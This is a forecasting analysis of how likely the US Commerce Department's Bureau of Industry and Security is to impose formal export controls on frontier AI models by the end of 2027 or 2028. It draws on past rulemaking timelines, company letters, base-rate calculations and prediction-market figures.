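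Such a law would need sixty votes in the Senate, which would require a compromise on whether it overrides state AI laws. Republicans in the Senate talks want it to do so, while Trahan's outline would override only the weaker state laws. Democrats have less reason to give way now that they control 30 governorships. Trump could still veto a compromise bill. His remarks about guardrails make a signature more plausible than it was in the summer, but he has not endorsed any bill.

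A safety law could also make a later export control easier to write, because it would define which models are dangerous and fund a government body to test them. BIS has found both tasks hard. Commerce might clear a model for release on condition that its weights stay in the United States. If it turned that condition into a published rule requiring permission to send weights abroad, the rule would be a formal export control, even though Congress had set out to pass a safety law.

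In the near term, passing the safety bills would more likely delay export controls than advance them. The lawmakers and officials who know most about frontier models would spend 2027 negotiating and then setting up the new system, and they could point to that system when anyone proposed export licenses as well. If the bills fail, Commerce can still impose license requirements by sending letters to individual companies. Congress would probably enact a formal control only if something like a Chinese theft of model weights happened while it was working on a defense bill. Commerce would issue a formal rule only if Trump decided that the control was worth a dispute with Beijing or the industry.

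## How often and how fast Commerce writes rules of this kind

If Congress is unlikely to act soon, a formal control would most likely come from the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can write a rule without new legislation. Its past rules give a starting estimate of how often that happens and how long it takes. Some controls took effect the day BIS published them. Others spent years as proposals, and most of those never took effect.

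### Eight measures and how long they took

The table dates each measure from the first official step. The cloud and reporting proposals would not have been export controls, but they show how Commerce has handled other AI rules.

| Measure | First official step | In force | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software | International agreement, 2013; US proposal, 20 May 2015 | 7 March 2022 | 6 years 9 months from the proposal | Took effect in a narrower form |
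| Emerging technologies, including AI | Notice, 19 November 2018 | Never for AI in general | 8 years so far | No general AI control |
| Geospatial AI software | Interim final rule, 6 January 2020 | 6 January 2020 | None | Apparently lapsed in January 2023 |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Executive order, 19 January 2021; proposal, 29 January 2024 | Never | Almost 6 years so far | Not finalized |
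| Advanced chips for China | Letters to companies, August 2022 | 7 to 21 October 2022 | 6 to 8 weeks | In force, with later changes |
| Reporting by frontier developers | Executive order, 30 October 2023; proposal, 11 September 2024 | Never | Order lasted under 15 months | Not finalized |
| Model weights | Interim final rule, 15 January 2025 | Compliance never required | None | Repealed 19 November 2026 |
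| Remote access to chips | Promise of a replacement rule, 13 May 2025 | 19 November 2026 | 18 months | In force |

### Proposals that stalled

In November 2018, three months after the Export Control Reform Act became law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public which emerging technologies it should control. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed 14 broad categories, including AI, for which it gave 11 examples such as neural networks, natural language processing and "AI cloud technologies". BIS expected the exercise to lead to proposed rules with new control list entries, but eight years later no entry covers AI in general.

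Commerce put a rule on brain-computer interfaces, another of the 14 categories, on its regulatory agenda and then withdrew it, according to *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the 2026 agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Commerce also withdrew a rule on "certain emerging technologies", which may have been what remained of the 2018 effort.

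According to the notice, once Commerce identifies a technology under ECRA's section on emerging technologies, it must require a license for exports of that technology, at least to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. If Commerce formally identified frontier models this way, it would have to require a license to export them to China, which is under a US arms embargo.

BIS may be about to use that section again. On 4 June 2026 it sent the White House an interim final rule called "Critical Technologies Controls" (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB*, 2026). The public description says only that the rule makes changes based on that section. The rule could cover AI models, but nothing published suggests that it does. BIS sent it five days before Anthropic released Fable 5, so it was not a reaction to that model.

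The slowest case concerned tools for breaking into computers. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control systems that deliver and direct "intrusion software", along with the know-how for developing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version on 20 May 2015 and gave the public two months to comment.

The first version of the rule received almost 300 comments. Many argued that the entries covered far more than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended, that routine security work would need licenses, and that the control on know-how could cripple legitimate research. The government went back to Wassenaar and obtained narrower wording in December 2017. BIS then took almost four years to publish *Information Security Controls* (2021), which also created a license exception for most destinations.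 This version drew only 12 comments. Some companies asked for more time to prepare, and BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022) moved the effective date from 19 January to 7 March 2022.

A rule on hosted access to models could have the same problem, because security teams and attackers make similar requests. A rule on closed weights probably would not, since few outside researchers need those weights for their work.

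The cloud proposal began with an order Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, telling Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Commerce published the proposal three years later, after Biden's officials had added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who train large AI models (Arnold & Porter, 2024). In its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, the AI policy database AGORA lists the measure as proposed but not enacted.

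The reporting rule would have required quarterly reports from companies that develop advanced models or own large computing clusters, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposal on Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, four months after the proposal, and Commerce never issued a final rule.

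These failures don't prove that asking for comments causes a rule to fail. Commerce may ask first when it is already unsure what it wants, and neither the cloud proposal nor the reporting proposal could use ECRA's exemption from ordinary rulemaking procedure. Still, if BIS started with a proposed rule, a control on models would have only a small chance of being in force by the end of 2027.

### Rules that took effect at once

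The January 2020 control on geospatial software is the closest precedent for a quick rule on AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect the day it was published, 20 days after an official signed it. It required a license for exports to every country except Canada, with one narrow exception for the US government. BIS took comments afterwards.

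The control covered software for training a neural network to recognize objects in satellite images and similar data, but only if the software had four listed features. One was a graphical interface for picking out examples, so a program without that interface needed no license. The rule restricted a training tool, not a trained model, so it would not count as a formal control in this forecast.

BIS used 0Y521, its code for temporary controls. Adding an entry requires the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, and each entry lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, if the US government has proposed the same control to an international group such as Wassenaar. Any further extension requires the head of BIS to find that it is in the national interest.

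The United States made its proposal to Wassenaar on time, but the group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited talks in 2021 did not settle the matter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore extended the control for a third year, the last ordinarily allowed, in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reported that BIS was preparing to make the control permanent. BIS does not seem to have done so. Two years after the entry's expiry date of 6 January 2023, the bureau's table of temporary entries, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, showed no further extension.

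BIS could use a temporary entry for model weights too, but making it last would be harder, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

BIS moved almost as fast on chips in October 2022, with a much larger rule. The limits on chipmaking equipment took effect on 7 October, those on Americans' support for certain Chinese chip plants on 12 October, and those on advanced chips on 21 October (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The official text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), appeared on 13 October, after the first two parts had taken effect. The rule is still formally interim, and Commerce's 2026 agenda lists the final version as still to be done. An interim rule on models could also last for years.

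A published rule is vulnerable until companies have to comply with it. The geospatial control required compliance immediately, and the October 2022 rule required it within two weeks at most. The weights rule allowed 120 days between publication and its main compliance date, and the administration changed during that time. A new rule with the same delay would have to be published by early September of 2027 or 2028 to meet that year's deadline.

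Commerce can also stop enforcing a rule far more easily than it can repeal one. It did so for the weights rule with a press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded a year later that the announcement was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

### How often letters become rules

Just Security's description of is-informed letters as frequent forerunners of public restrictions fits the best-known letters about AI and chips only up to 2024.

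| Letter | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, Nvidia and AMD | Top AI chips for China | Public rule in October 2022 |
| Mid-2023, Nvidia | Top AI chips for parts of the Middle East | Public rule in October 2023 |
| November 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC | Advanced AI chips made for Chinese customers | Public rule in January 2025 |
| April 2025, Nvidia | H20 chip for China | Policy reversed in July 2025 |
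| May 2025, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Chip-design software for China | Withdrawn in July 2025 |
| June 2026, Anthropic | Two models, worldwide | Withdrawn after 18 days |

Nvidia received its 2022 letter on 26 August, six weeks before the first parts of the chip rule took effect. The rule codified the recent letters, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). The 2023 and 2024 letters also led to rules within a few months.

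Of the six letters, all three from the Biden administration became public rules, but none of the three from Trump's second term has. BIS withdrew the letters on chip-design software after about five weeks, as part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on rare earths. In these cases the letters worked as bargaining tools, and a published rule would have been harder to trade away.

Six cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the sample is biased because companies usually disclose a letter only when it affects their revenue. At least one letter under Trump was followed by public action. In September 2020, during his first term, BIS wrote to suppliers of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and that December it publicly blacklisted the company.

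The letter to Anthropic is now almost six months old. If it had been an early version of a rule, as the August 2022 letters were, Commerce would probably have published the rule by now.

### A base rate

The simplest estimate assumes that BIS publishes rules of this kind at a constant average rate. If that rate is r per year, the chance of at least one rule within t years is 1 − e^(−rt).

ECRA became law on 13 August 2018, about 8.31 years before 5 December 2026. In that time BIS published two controls on AI-specific software or models: the geospatial control and the weights rule. Two divided by 8.31 is about 0.24 a year. The end of 2027 is 1.07 years away and the end of 2028 is 2.07 years away, which gives these results:

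- By the end of 2027: 1 − e^(−0.24 × 1.07), or about 23%.
- By the end of 2028: 1 − e^(−0.24 × 2.07), or about 39%.

However, the geospatial control did not cover a model. Counting only the weights rule halves the rate to 0.12 a year and lowers the probabilities to about 12% and 22%.

Even the weights rule was never a formal control in force, so by that standard there have been no cases. The formula would then give a probability of zero, which is clearly too low. One alternative is to assume that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the wait for the first case. If the wait has lasted T years so far, the chance that it ends within another t years is t ÷ (T + t). For the end of 2027, that is 1.07 ÷ 9.38, or about 11%.

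| Cases counted | Number | Counting from | By end of 2027 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geospatial software, intrusion software and weights | 3 | August 2018 | 32% | 53% |
| Geospatial software and weights | 2 | August 2018 | 23% | 39% |
| Weights only | 1 | August 2018 | 12% | 22% |
| Weights only | 1 | November 2022 | 23% | 40% |
| Formal controls in force | 0 | August 2018 | 11% | 20% |
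| Formal controls in force | 0 | November 2022 | 21% | 34% |

The starting date matters about as much as the choice of cases. Hardly anyone in government was thinking about controls on general-purpose models before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which is a good reason to leave out the earlier years. But that leaves only four years of record, and the one rule in it came from an administration that has since left office.

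The rate is also very uncertain because it rests on only two cases in 8.31 years. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.87 cases a year, so the chance of a rule by the end of 2028 could be anywhere from 6% to 83%.

The constant-rate assumption is also doubtful, because it treats each month as equally likely to produce a rule, whoever is president and whatever models can do. Models are far more capable than they were in 2020, and officials have shown in the past six months that they will restrict one, so the true rate may be higher than the average. But the administration that will be in office at both deadlines has just repealed the only published control on weights, which suggests a lower rate. We cannot tell from the historical record which consideration is stronger.

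The most defensible starting range for the probability of a binding control on models is roughly 11% to 21% by the end of 2027 and 20% to 34% by the end of 2028, based on the two rows with no cases. The higher figures cover a broader category because they include geospatial or intrusion software.

### What BIS has the capacity to do

A shortage of staff or money could delay a rule that officials want. BIS wants to hire more enforcement agents, but they would not help draft a definition of a frontier model.

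The group that drafts software controls may be small, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the same official as the contact for the geospatial control, its 2022 extension and the intrusion software rule. But BIS issued at least seven major chip rules between October 2022 and November 2026, or about one every seven months, and one of them also contained the weights control. Its January 2026 rule on chips for China took effect on publication, without prior public comment.

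Policy appears to be the bureau's main constraint. BIS added no company to the Entity List, its main blacklist, from November 2025 until at least July 2026. By then the gap was the longest since 2008, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that S&P Global cites. The gap had ended by 23 November 2026, when Commerce blacklisted the data center company Megaspeed. A decision to avoid annoying China explains the gap better than a lack of staff, because the additions stopped in the month that Trump and Xi agreed their trade truce, and adding a company takes much less drafting than creating a new control.

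BIS took 18 months to replace the January 2025 rule, which also looks more like indecision than overwork. When Commerce answered GAO's questions in January 2026, more than eight months after promising the repeal, it had not yet taken the steps that a repeal requires. BIS's withdrawal of the draft in March and the later split between agencies are further signs of indecision.

Such delays could still cause a rule to miss the deadlines. If a rule took 18 months, officials would have to begin by the end of June 2026 for it to be in force by the end of 2027, or by the end of June 2027 for it to be in force by the end of 2028. If they worked as fast as in 2022, when the first restrictions came six weeks after the first letter, they could start as late as mid-November of 2027 or 2028.

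A rough calculation shows how much the time needed to write a rule matters. Suppose officials have no draft under way, decide to write a rule on AI models at a rate of 0.12 a year, and take six weeks to finish half of such rules and 18 months to finish the other half. The slower rules could not be finished by the end of 2027, so the chance of a rule by then falls from 12% to about 6%. The chance by the end of 2028 falls from 22% to about 14%. The reduction would be smaller if BIS already has an undisclosed draft.

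Commerce's published plans show no such draft. MLex's *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026) reported in July that BIS intended to issue an export control plan for AI technology that year. The November chip rule probably fulfilled that plan. But the agenda is an unreliable guide to timing. The 2026 agenda that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarized listed a control on gun suppressors as a long-term action, with nothing expected for 12 months, but BIS adopted it the same year.

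### Published forecasts

Forecasting sites have given much higher and much lower probabilities, mostly because their questions differed. The highest is Manifold's 77% for a policy by 2028 to control exports of frontier models. If the deadline is the end of 2027, that figure implies a constant rate of about 1.4 policies a year, nearly six times the rate of AI-specific rules since 2018. If the deadline is the end of 2028, it implies about three times the historical rate.

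Traders may expect the government to become much more active, but the market's loose wording could also explain the gap, so the 77% can't be read as the chance of a formal control.

The probability on Manifold that another American model will face a binding restriction before 2027 is 52%. That looks too high or out of date, because less than four weeks remain and no second directive is publicly known.

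The RAND Forecasting Initiative's final forecast gave a 5% chance of new controls in 2025. That figure is a poor guide to the annual rate, because most of the time in which they could be introduced had passed by then. The terms of RAND's later question, on frontier AI, are the closest to a formal control.
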